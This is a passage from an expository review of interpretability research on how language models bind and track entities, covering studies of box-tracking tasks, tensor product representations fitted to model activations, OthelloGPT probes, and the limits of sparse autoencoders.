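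Their next experiment avoided this problem by using only questions that the model had answered correctly. It tested whether the model works through the changes one at a time at the last token, with each layer building on the one before. In the example, Box 2 holds the book, then the book and the coin, and finally the book, the coin and the key. If the model went through these states in order, probes for the earlier states should work best in earlier layers. But earlier and later states became readable at about the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the relevant statements in parallel.

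### How a removal works

A model can account for an object being put into a box just by gathering the statements about that box. Tang and colleagues found that the model handles "Put the coin into Box 2" much as it handles "The book is in Box 2", using the same subspaces to carry each object's place in the order. Removal is harder to explain because the model has to leave the removed object out of its answer.

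One study compared texts that did and did not describe an object being removed from a box, and measured how highly the model ranked that object as the next word. When the object was removed, its rank fell relative to the other objects, as it should. But it also fell, though by less, when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the question.

Tang and colleagues then used probes to find a signal they call a remove tag. In a phrase such as "Remove the cup from Box 3", the probes could read this tag at both "cup" and "3". To find out which one the model uses, the researchers erased the directions that the probes relied on, first at one token and then at the other. Erasing the tag at the object made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model apparently didn't use the tag at the box number, even though it was the more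 informative of the two, so this is another case in which decoding a signal is a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

The model computes the vector at "cup" before it processes "from Box 3", so the tag there can mark a cup as removed but can't specify which box it came from. The tag therefore affects the cup whichever box the question is about. This shortcut causes no errors in the original task, because no object is ever in two boxes.

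Tang and colleagues used this account to predict three kinds of text on which the models should wrongly leave out an object, then tested 300 examples of each:

| What the text describes | CodeLlama-13B fails | Llama-3.1-70B fails |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
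| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The second row is the cleanest test. A reader might think the instruction about the hat is a mistake and assume that the hat is gone, but the example with the two pills doesn't have this ambiguity. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 73% to 74% of these failures, so in most of them the model had not simply lost the information about the object.

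The third row goes against the account, at least for the larger model. A tag that didn't depend on the box or the order of events should have suppressed the peach, but Llama-3.1-70B almost never left it out. In the smaller model, erasing the tag repaired only 24% of the failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that these texts also require the model to put the operations in order, which is a separate problem. How the larger model orders the operations remains unexplained.

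### When two boxes swap their contents

Swapping the contents of two boxes seems to require a real update, since the text doesn't say which objects change places. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied this case in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In their task, boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, the items in R and S are then swapped, and the model is asked what R contains.

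Oh and Demberg start from binding IDs: R and the rabbit have ID 1, S and the sock have ID 2, and T and the toy have ID 3. One possibility is that the model rewrites all the pairings as soon as it has read the swap. The alternative is that it leaves them alone and applies a correction when it looks up the answer. For a swap of pairs i and j, the correction is

ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other pair

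A question about R starts with ID 1, the correction turns 1 into 2, and ID 2 leads to the sock.

Activation patching supported the second account. Information about the sock went straight from the word "sock" in the opening list to the answer, while information about the boxes went through the sentence describing the swap. Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the swap, where the model could have stored a complete new record, and the colon after "Answer", where the model responds. Patching the colon had the stronger effect, but this is weak evidence because the model produces its answer from that position. The result for the full stop is more informative. Patching it mainly affected one box, but should have changed the answers for all three if that position had held all their new contents.

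A small number of attention heads produce most of this behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, keeping 38 of the 672 heads and replacing the other heads' outputs with averages gave 89% accuracy, against 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. To test whether these heads match IDs, Oh and Demberg changed the ID in the question, which redirected attention to the other pair. Changing the IDs in the list had the same effect, and changing both cancelled out, as expected if the heads match IDs. But in the two Llama models, changing both still redirected attention, so the evidence for matching is weaker there.

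Oh and Demberg say their result agrees with that of Tang and colleagues, and on the main question it does. Neither study found a complete updated record, and both found that the model does most of its processing after the question. But the swap shows that the model can gather information late and still do so in steps, because it has to get from R to S before it can get from S to the sock. The main experiments used a single swap, and a follow-up added a second, irrelevant one, so they don't show what happens when one swap builds on another.

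### Models trained to keep track

Models trained on tasks that require tracking changes behave quite differently. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After every shuffle, the model had to output the objects' current order.

The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one by one, but they found no sign of it. Some models instead combined neighbouring shuffles. Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, and for shuffles a, b, c and d,

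abcd = (ab)(cd)

One layer can therefore work out ab and cd at the same time, and the next layer can combine the results. If the vector at position t starts with only the shuffle at t, then after l layers it holds the combined result of the last 2ˡ shuffles. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, because 2⁷ is 128.

The other models took a shortcut first. Any shuffle can be made from a series of two-object swaps, and the number of swaps needed for a given shuffle is either always odd or always even. Of the six possible orders of three objects, half need an odd number of swaps and half an even number. By counting the shuffles so far that need an odd number of swaps, a model can rule out half the orders in a few layers. It then finds the right one among the rest by combining shuffles as before. Models that took the shortcut usually did worse on long sequences. Which method a model learned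 depended on its design and earlier training, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples.

Li, Guo and Andreas inferred these methods from patching and probes. If a model combines neighbours, the stretch of early tokens that no longer matters should double in length with each layer, and the share of positions where a probe can read the current order should grow in the same way. They found both patterns, but caution that these are necessary for the method and don't prove that the model uses it. Even so, these models have an up-to-date record at each token, although they don't build it by editing the record at the previous token.

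Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch on short programs. A program might contain the lines a = 7, b = a and c = b, mixed with irrelevant lines, and end by asking for c. The model has to follow the chain from c to b to a to 7, which programmers call dereferencing, and chains had up to four steps. The task requires combining facts that depend on one another more than overwriting old ones.

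The model went through three phases in training:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answered with a digit, more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56% | Mostly gave the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% by the end | Followed the chain |

To see how the final model tracks the number, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activations into the original run. The number's influence moved from line to line. In the example, it would reach the "a" in b = a at around layers 6 and 7, then the "b" in c = b a layer or so later, and the question by layer 10. One attention head carried the number through both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses parts instead of using separate machinery for each chain length. The number and the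 variable's name also had their own subspaces. Swapping only one subspace's contents between programs had the intended effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

The model kept using a shortcut it had learned early. When the answer was on the first line, it often still copied that number directly to the output, and it followed the chain only when the shortcut would fail.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only what it needs, not the full state of the program. But it must do some of the tracking before it reads the question. The question comes last, so it can't affect the vectors at b = a and c = b, and the number has already reached those lines. The record seems incomplete for long chains, since the signal disappeared after the second line of the chain in four-step programs.

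### Why the strategies differ

The task may determine which strategy a model learns. Tang and colleagues point out that their operations name the objects being moved. "Move the key in Box 1 to Box 2" gives the key's current location, so a model can ignore the key's earlier moves. A shuffle, however, refers only to positions. If it moves whatever is first to fourth place, for example, the model needs the earlier shuffles to work out which object that is.

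Training may also affect whether a model keeps an up-to-date record. The shuffling models had to output the current order at every step, so a model that worked out the order only when asked would have failed. A model trained on ordinary text learns to predict the next word, which usually doesn't depend on the contents of all seven boxes.

If this explanation is right, pretrained models should behave differently when operations don't name the objects, as in "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2". Kim and Schuster included such moves in one version of the box task, and *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) used them in sequences of up to 32 operations so that each answer depends on a longer chain of changes. Tang and colleagues used only moves that name the object, so their results don't show whether models keep a running record when the task requires one.

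### How many updates can a fixed number of layers handle?

A transformer with 40 layers gives each token 40 rounds of processing, however long the text is. If each update depended on the result of the previous one and took one layer, the model would run out of layers after 40 updates. If the model instead combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, 64,000 shuffles need only 16 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the text, so a long enough text would need more rounds than the model has layers.

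Models can avoid this for some tasks. With three objects, a model can work out the final order by counting, which attention can do over a whole text at once. No such method is known for five or more objects. Tracking shuffles of five objects is among the hardest problems in the complexity class NC¹, while transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track such shuffles in texts of every length.

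*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four kinds, illustrated with variables in a program. The third column shows whether an idealised transformer of fixed depth could track each kind over inputs of any length. The last column shows how four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna) did on long inputs.

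| Update | Example | Possible in theory? | Recent models, at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | x = 4 | Yes | Strong |
| Overwrite it | x = 4, later x = 2 | Yes | Strong |
| Change it based on its old value | x = x + 5 | Yes | Fall to chance |
| Swap two variables | x, y = y, x | No, if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ | Fall to chance |

The box task of Tang and colleagues belongs in the second row, because each move overwrites an object's previous location. A model therefore only needs to find the object's last move, which helps to explain why models can do the task without a running record.

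Depth can't be the whole reason for the failures in the lower rows, because the third kind of update is possible in theory. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Small transformers trained on up to 256 updates became less accurate on much longer sequences, even for variables set only once. Similarly, the shuffling models' accuracy dropped steeply soon after the lengths they had trained on. Recurrent networks carry a state from token to token and update it each time. When trained on the same data, they handled the first three kinds of update perfectly at up to 64,000 updates, but not the swaps.

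Updates of the last two kinds are also sensitive to errors, because a mistake at almost any step changes the final answer. The benchmark's creators measured this sensitivity in a set of real Python functions and found that the functions clustered at two extremes, with hardly any step affecting the result in some and nearly every step affecting it in others.

Written reasoning relaxes the limit on depth, because every token a model writes becomes part of its input and gives it another pass through all the layers. If it writes "after the third swap, R contains the toy", it can work out the fourth swap from that sentence instead of the whole history. Tang and colleagues cite several studies in which this lifted the constraint, and they give a second reason it helps. The tag that links a removal to a particular box fades as more operations follow, and a model that writes down intermediate states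 only has to preserve these tags over short stretches. But a text with 10,000 swaps may require thousands of written states, and an error in one carries over to the later ones.

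## Can a formula of roles and fillers reproduce a model's representations?

Binding IDs, remove tags and pointers each account for part of an activation, usually the part that leads to one kind of answer, but none predicts the whole vector for a new sentence. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a formula that could, the tensor product representation (TPR). He proposed it as a way for neural networks to store symbolic structures, during the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn had started. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, ask whether ordinary language models learn something like it without being designed to.

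### Multiplying fillers by roles

A TPR describes a structure as a set of roles, such as subject and object, and the fillers that occupy them, such as "cats" and "dogs". Each role and each filler has its own vector. Binding a filler f to a role r means multiplying every number in f by every number in r. The result, f ⊗ r, is a matrix with fᵢ × rⱼ in row i and column j. Adding up the matrices for all the pairs gives the whole structure:

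T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let "cats" be (1.5, 0.8) and "dogs" (2.0, −0.3), as before. Let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role (0.8, −0.6). The table ignores the verb, and each bracket in it is one row of a matrix:

| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's matrix | (0.90, 1.20), (0.48, 0.64) | (1.20, 1.60), (−0.18, −0.24) |
| Object's matrix | (1.60, −1.20), (−0.24, 0.18) | (1.20, −0.90), (0.64, −0.48) |
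| Sum | (2.50, 0.00), (0.24, 0.82) | (2.40, 0.70), (0.46, −0.72) |

The sums differ, whereas a plain sum of the word vectors would be the same for both sentences. To find out who is chasing, multiply the matrix by the subject vector. For "cats chase dogs", the first row gives 2.50 × 0.6 + 0.00 × 0.8 = 1.5 and the second gives 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is the vector for "cats". The same multiplication turns the other matrix into (2.0, −0.3), or "dogs". This step, called unbinding, works because the subject vector has length one and is perpendicular to the object vector:

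(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂) r₁ = f₁ (r₁ · r₁) + f₂ (r₂ · r₁) = f₁

The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular. Zhang and McCoy explain that if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, each role has an unbinding vector whose inner product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other. For example, if the subject's role vector were (1, 0) and the object's were (0.6, 0.8), the subject's unbinding vector would be (1, −0.75). With more roles than dimensions, unbinding is only approximate.

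A language model's activations are vectors of a fixed length, not matrices. McCoy and colleagues therefore add a learned matrix W, which reshapes the result, and a constant vector b:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

For a fixed role r, W(f ⊗ r) equals the filler f multiplied by a matrix that depends on r. The formula is therefore a version of Wattenberg and Viégas's scheme, which uses one matrix per slot. Unlike simple binding IDs, it can keep several role-filler pairs distinct within a single vector.

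### Roles for nested phrases

"The cat that the dog bites chases the mouse" has two subjects, so it needs more roles than subject and object. One solution is to give every position in the sentence's syntax tree its own role, named after the path from the word to the main verb. The cat is then the subject, and the dog is the subject of the clause that modifies the subject.

The other solution builds the longer role out of shorter ones by multiplying the vectors for the steps of the path. The filler of a role can then be a whole clause. Unbinding the clause from the cat gives a representation of "the dog bites", and unbinding the subject from that gives "dog". The representation grows quickly as the path gets longer. If each role vector has ten numbers, a path of three steps takes up 1,000 numbers for every number in the filler.

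These solutions make different claims about a model. If every path has an unrelated vector, nothing learned about subjects of main clauses applies to subjects of inner clauses, whereas if longer roles are products of shorter ones, the model reuses the same parts at every depth. McCoy and colleagues use only the first kind of role, so their experiments can show that words recombine with positions but not that positions at different depths share parts.

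### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. They first label the words and roles in a large set of inputs. They then fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the squared error between the formula's output and the network's activations. Finally, on new inputs, they replace the network's activations with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer. The formula has to reproduce everything in the activation that matters for the task, whereas a probe only has to find one piece of information.

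The result depends on which roles the researchers choose. For the small networks that reverse lists of letters, they tried five sets:

| What the role records | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Place from the left | second | 6 |
| Place from the right | third from the end | 6 |
| Both places | second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbouring letters | between Q and Z | 729 |
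| Nothing | present | 1 |

When each letter's role was its place counted from both the left and the right, the formula's vectors produced the correct reversed list at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Counting only from the right did nearly as well. Counting only from the left did poorly, although it would be a good way to record a list. Using a letter's neighbours as its role also did worse than counting from both ends, despite having 35 times as many roles to fit.

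The pattern extended to other tasks and network designs. With both places as the role, average accuracy was at least 97.3% for every combination of four designs and three tasks that depend on order. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant, the formula without any structure also worked reasonably well. The method can therefore detect when a network needs little structure.

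### What a full stop stores

McCoy and colleagues next tested seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. They examined the vector for the full stop, the first token at which a left-to-right model has the whole sentence available. To see what this vector contained, they trained a separate small transformer to reproduce the sentence from the vector alone. It was always right on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". On more varied sentences, which included passives and subordinate clauses, it usually reproduced more than half of them without a single wrong word.

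They then gave this decoder the formula's output instead. With three roles (subject, verb and object), it reproduced all the simple sentences. But for the varied sentences, roles based on word position worked much better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained new decoders to write out the sentence's tree rather than its words. The vector at the full stop seems to hold mainly the words in order, from which a decoder can work out the grammar. This doesn't contradict the results from structural probes, because those read the vectors at the words themselves.

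The decoder was often more accurate on the formula's vectors than on the model's real vectors, which it had been trained on. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, accuracy was 71% on the real vectors and 96% on the formula's. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the model implements a symbolic structure imperfectly and that the formula is a clean version of that structure. They connect this with Smolensky's view that neural networks approximate symbol systems.

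At least some of the improvement has a simpler explanation. The researchers compute the formula's vector from the correct words and positions, so it contains them even where the model's own vector has lost them. McCoy and colleagues caution that a successful formula can contain information that the network lacks. The 71% is therefore the better guide to what can be recovered from the full stop. This experiment also can't show that the language model uses the structure, because a separate network read the vectors.

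### Replacing a model's whole record of a problem

To address this gap, the researchers had GPT-OSS itself, a model with 20 billion parameters, answer problems using the formula's vectors. They replaced the model's own vectors for every token of the problem, at all 25 layers, but kept its vectors for the instructions and worked examples. The six tasks were arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

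They assumed that each token stores itself and every token before it. A role therefore consists of two positions: the stored word's and the storing token's. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" as subject-stored-at-verb, and the vector at "poet" contains it as subject-stored-at-object. With these roles, GPT-OSS stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy on all six tasks. Roles that let each token store only itself did worse, so tokens seem to combine several role-filler pairs. In the three sentence tasks, roles based on word position did almost as well as those based on grammar.

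The largest gap was in arithmetic. The formula adds a separate term for each number, so it has no term for a product of two numbers. If GPT-OSS normally works out part of the answer while reading the problem, the replacement would erase that work and the model would have to redo it while answering. This may explain the gap, though McCoy and colleagues didn't test it. Either way, the formula captures the model's record of a problem but not the computation that solves it.

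### Editing one role or filler

Because the formula is a sum, one can change a single pair without touching the others. To put a new filler in a role, subtract the old pair and add the new one:

h′ = h − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

To move a filler to a new position, keep f and change r. The method is called constituent surgery, and the edit that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer was an example. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 trials of each. The model gave the answer that fitted the edited problem in 90.3% of cases on average. Among the kinds of edit were:

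| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

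In the first row, for example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Moving a relative clause is harder, because it shifts several words and may require changing one of the verbs from singular to plural.

Moving an adjective also changes its place in the word order, so these edits might work without affecting grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that make the same change to the word order but different changes to the structure. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place, and from a phrase attached to the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same change in position shifts it from the object to a phrase attached to the object.

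If the edits changed only word order, each would also work on the other's sentence. Edits worked on their own sentences 94% to 100% of the time. When the researchers swapped them, they worked at most 7% of the time in twelve of sixteen comparisons. In the other four, all with relative clauses, they worked 38% to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS's representations are therefore sensitive to grammatical structure, although the higher success rates with relative clauses suggest that word order still has some influence.

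The edits above changed every token that should contain information about the edited word. When the researchers changed only the word's own token, edits to fillers worked almost as well, but edits to roles worked much less well. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word's own token and to spread its place in the structure over the tokens that follow.

### New combinations of words and roles

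None of these results shows that the representation is systematic. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can store a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, and the formula becomes a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that gave each combination of letter and position its own random vector. DISCOVER reproduced that network's behaviour well on combinations from the fitting data but failed completely on new ones.

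The crucial test is therefore to withhold some pairs while fitting the formula. The researchers compare the result with the best score one could expect if a model's pairs shared no parts. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the fitting data never had A first, C third or D fourth. The formula could still place M, Q and W correctly, leaving three letters for three places. Those letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1, or 6, ways, so the chance of getting the list right is 1/6. With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!, which is about 4% for four pairs.

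In the middle layers of all seven language models, the formula scored far above this baseline on lists and on sentences with two clauses. The two-clause sentences have separate roles for the subject and object of each clause, which are needed to distinguish Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary." The formula also passed the test on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. On arithmetic, it scored 43% with two withheld pairs in a preliminary test, below the 50% expected by chance.

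The success on full stops depended on a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions. In preliminary tests with five withheld pairs on three of the models, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The researchers used one set of withheld pairs to choose the strength of the penalty and another for the main results, so the success is unlikely to come from tuning the method to the test. The penalty also can't put shared parts into activations that have none. But the failure without it shows that a formula can fit the activations closely without finding the parts they share.

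A more serious limitation is that most of these tests can't distinguish grammatical roles from positions in the word order. McCoy and colleagues deliberately used rigid templates in which each role always fell on the same word position. Otherwise, a noun withheld as subject might have appeared in the same position in another role, which could have helped the formula predict the withheld pair. The experiment with "popular" does separate role from position, but it didn't withhold any pairs. Together, the experiments are good evidence for reusable grammatical roles in GPT-OSS, though no single experiment tests for them directly.

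Reusable parts also don't guarantee that a model can handle combinations it didn't see in its own training. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that training may give vectors a regular structure only for the combinations in the training data.

### Four methods from one formula

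If activations really have this form, the formula should explain why other interpretability methods work. Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They derived four familiar methods from the formula and compared them with the usual versions:

- **Analogies.** Replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject should change the activation by W((f_lawyer − f_doctor) ⊗ r_subject), whatever the verb and object are. Differences computed from the formula solved analogies between sentences at least as well as differences between real activations.
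- **Linear probes.** Approximately undoing W, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with each filler vector are all linear steps, so together they make a linear probe. Such probes, with no training of their own, were 90% to 100% accurate on embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. Ordinary trained probes scored 96% to 100%.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** These tools break activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Zhang and McCoy built one with a feature for each pair, such as actor-as-subject. On average, it reproduced 96% of the variation in the activations.
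- **Activation patching.** Instead of copying an activation from another sentence, they computed the change that the formula predicted for a new subject. Across layers and tokens, the effects had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching in three language models.

The formula explained 90% to 94% of the variation between sentences in three embedding models, and 64% to 74% in three language models' representations at the full stop. The language model result is less impressive than it looks, because only three words changed between sentences. The unexplained variation, most of which presumably depends on combinations of words, may include the most interesting part of a sentence's meaning. A sum with one term per word can't represent those combinations.

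Zhang and McCoy's autoencoders can't make up for the variation that the formula leaves unexplained. In GPT-OSS, the formula explained 74% of the variation, while the autoencoder derived from it reproduced 98%. The autoencoder can do better because it receives the real activation as input and can pass on variation that the formula doesn't explain.

Three of the four derivations also don't require reusable parts. Analogies, autoencoders and patching would work just as well if each role-filler pair had its own unrelated vector, as long as the activation was the sum of these vectors. Even the probes are weak evidence for reusable parts, because Zhang and McCoy's filler and role vectors were long enough for the formula to act as a lookup table. Their best evidence comes from a smaller experiment on embedding models, in which seven nouns never appeared as subjects in the fitting data and seven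 others never appeared as objects. On sentences with these missing pairs, the share of variation explained fell only from 97% to 95%.

### Squares as roles on an Othello board

In a board game, it is clear what the roles are. Researchers had already trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, and found that linear probes could read the whole board from its activations. Those probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three states (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's piece). *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) treats the squares as roles and the states as fillers.

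Their probe converts an activation into a matrix B, then gives square s and state c the score

rₛᵀ B f_c

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, the role-filler formula was 99% accurate. It matched the accuracy of the linear probes but used 58% as many parameters. Shrinking the linear probes to that size by a standard method cut their accuracy to 85%. When Lee and colleagues used the role and filler vectors to change a piece on the model's internal board, the moves the model predicted matched the new board almost perfectly.

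However, high accuracy isn't evidence of shared parts. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with artificial ones, made by adding up a random vector for each combination of square and state. These have no shared parts, but a role-filler probe reached 99% accuracy on them too.

The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. In the real model, about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board, far more than in the control. Distance in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between the vectors, compared with 24% in the control. OthelloGPT's activations therefore contain some structure that unrelated vectors would lack. But Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself represents the board as a TPR, or that it uses separate parts for squares and states.

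### Could a formula like this fit anything?

A method with enough freedom can find almost any structure in any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this for a family of methods that includes distributed alignment search. These methods map activations to new coordinates (linearly, in distributed alignment search), swap some of them between two inputs, map the result back, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

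Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be any reversible function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs have different activations and that every possible output has some activation that produces it. Roughly, a flexible map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the map carries out the algorithm rather than the network.

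Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They took language models with random weights, which can't do any task, and tested them on naming the person who receives something in a sentence. Their flexible maps made the untrained models match the proposed algorithm on 100% of the exchanges.

DISCOVER is much less exposed to this problem. Sutter and colleagues say that it doesn't arise for linear maps, and the TPR formula is linear in the fillers and in the roles. It can't respond to a combination of words except by adding their separate terms. With place from the left as the role, for example, any such formula must satisfy

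h(Q M Z) − h(Q S) + h(V S) = h(V M Z)

There is no reason to expect a network to satisfy this equation unless it stores lists in something like this way. Some role schemes failed, which confirms that the formula doesn't fit everything. The schemes that count position from the left and from the right have the same number of roles but often gave very different results. For lists of words, a scheme with 301 roles that identified each word by the one before it did worse than a scheme with 12 roles for position in the list.

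This answers the objection about flexible maps but not the one about lookup tables, because DISCOVER also fitted a network that used an unrelated vector for each pair, and only testing on the withheld pairs revealed this. A good fit also does not show that a network uses the tensor product in particular. McCoy and colleagues note that the main rival schemes for binding vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, are special cases of their formula. Their evidence supports the general pattern of multiplying fillers by roles and adding the results.

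The experiment on full stops would also benefit from Sutter and colleagues' control. An untrained transformer mixes the vectors of earlier words at random, and a separately trained decoder might also recover a sentence from that mixture. If the formula fitted an untrained model equally well, we could conclude little from its success about what training had produced. This is less of a concern for the experiments on GPT-OSS, because the trained model itself had to give the answers.

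Researchers can still choose the roles. For the Python task, McCoy and colleagues used 3,771 roles, some as specific as the third token of a function called "alter" that comes second in the program. More roles give the formula more freedom to fit the representations, but this can't fully explain its success, because for syllogisms, roles based on the task did better than those based on word position despite being fewer (1,772 compared with 1,956).

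McCoy and colleagues also wrote the rules that assign these roles, and generated the problems from templates so that the rules would always apply. They did this to study how models represent structure when the structure is already clear. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, for a small network on an artificial task. The formula can't predict an activation without roles, so on ordinary text someone would first have to assign one to every word, including in sentences where "who helped the doctor" could describe either of two people.

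## Do general-purpose interpretability tools show who did what to whom?

The methods that find bindings in a model all start from a guess about what the model contains. Feng and Steinhardt built texts to test for matching IDs, and McCoy and colleagues assigned a role to every word before fitting their formula. Someone who audits a model for unexpected behaviour often has no such guess, so they use general-purpose tools, which break an activation into whatever concepts it seems to contain.

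### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few reusable vectors. Its first half turns the activation x into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and its second half rebuilds the activation from them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and b is a constant vector. The network has many more features than x has dimensions, but training discourages it from using many at once. If activations are sums of concept vectors, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, the features should match those vectors.

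Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that training rewards only accurate reconstruction. A person or another model has to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most. A feature that responds to "cats" only when the word is the object of a verb could easily end up labelled "cats".

Wattenberg and Viégas argue that each of the main ways a network might bind concepts could mislead a tool like this. Suppose a layer binds by matrix, adding a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, so that the vector at token i becomes tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁. If v is the direction for toxic content, a toxic word shows up along v at its own token and along Av at the next token. An autoencoder would list these as two separate features, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Someone who found only Av could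 use it to detect toxic content well but still fail to make the model less toxic by changing it, because v may have more influence on the next word.

Nesting increases the number of echoes. If one matrix marks the left branch of a syntax tree and another marks the right, a word three branches down can have any of eight directions, depending on its path. The active echo still shows which position the concept fills, but a reader has to know which features are echoes of one another.

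If the network multiplies concept vectors together, as in a tensor product, every pair of concepts can have its own direction, and most pairs are too rare for an autoencoder to learn. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring architecture", the training text might mention inspiring things and architecture often enough for the autoencoder to learn a feature for each, but not mention them together often enough for it to learn a feature for the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas call such undiscovered features dark matter.

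Binding IDs cause a different problem, because they mean something only in pairs, and an autoencoder processes one activation at a time. Wattenberg and Viégas add that the IDs could be almost random, as long as different pairs get different ones, in which case an autoencoder might find no pattern. That now seems too pessimistic, since Dai and colleagues found that IDs follow the order of items in the text. An autoencoder could well learn a feature for "second in the list". But this feature would look like a fact about word order, and a reader couldn't tell from the list of features that two tokens with it belong together.

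Wattenberg and Viégas call these arguments conjectural. One remedy they suggest is to train autoencoders on the differences between tokens' vectors, because syntax probes find grammatical relations in those differences.

### Tests of autoencoders

Zhang and McCoy also trained ordinary autoencoders, without specifying a feature for each word in each role. These matched the word-role pairs less well than the guided autoencoders did.

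Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether features add up when words combine. They inserted up to five adjectives into sentences such as "This is a shovel" to make sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel". This typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's features, and the losses grew with each adjective. If features simply added up, the token "shovel" would have kept its old features and gained some for yellow. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in earlier layers.

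Wide autoencoders kept such features on artificial activations made from known concepts, so the losses suggest that features in real models often respond to combinations of words. The losses don't show that these features record which adjective belongs to which noun, because each sentence had only one noun.

*PolySAE* (2026) adds products of features to the autoencoder's reconstruction so that it can represent combinations directly. One combination joins a feature for "Black" with one for "Americans". Of about 50 million pairs drawn from 10,000 features, 292,361 had a noticeable interaction. The pairs must be unordered, because 10,000 features would form about 100 million ordered pairs. An interaction between "cats" and "dogs" would therefore be the same whichever animal did the chasing, unless the features themselves already specified the roles.

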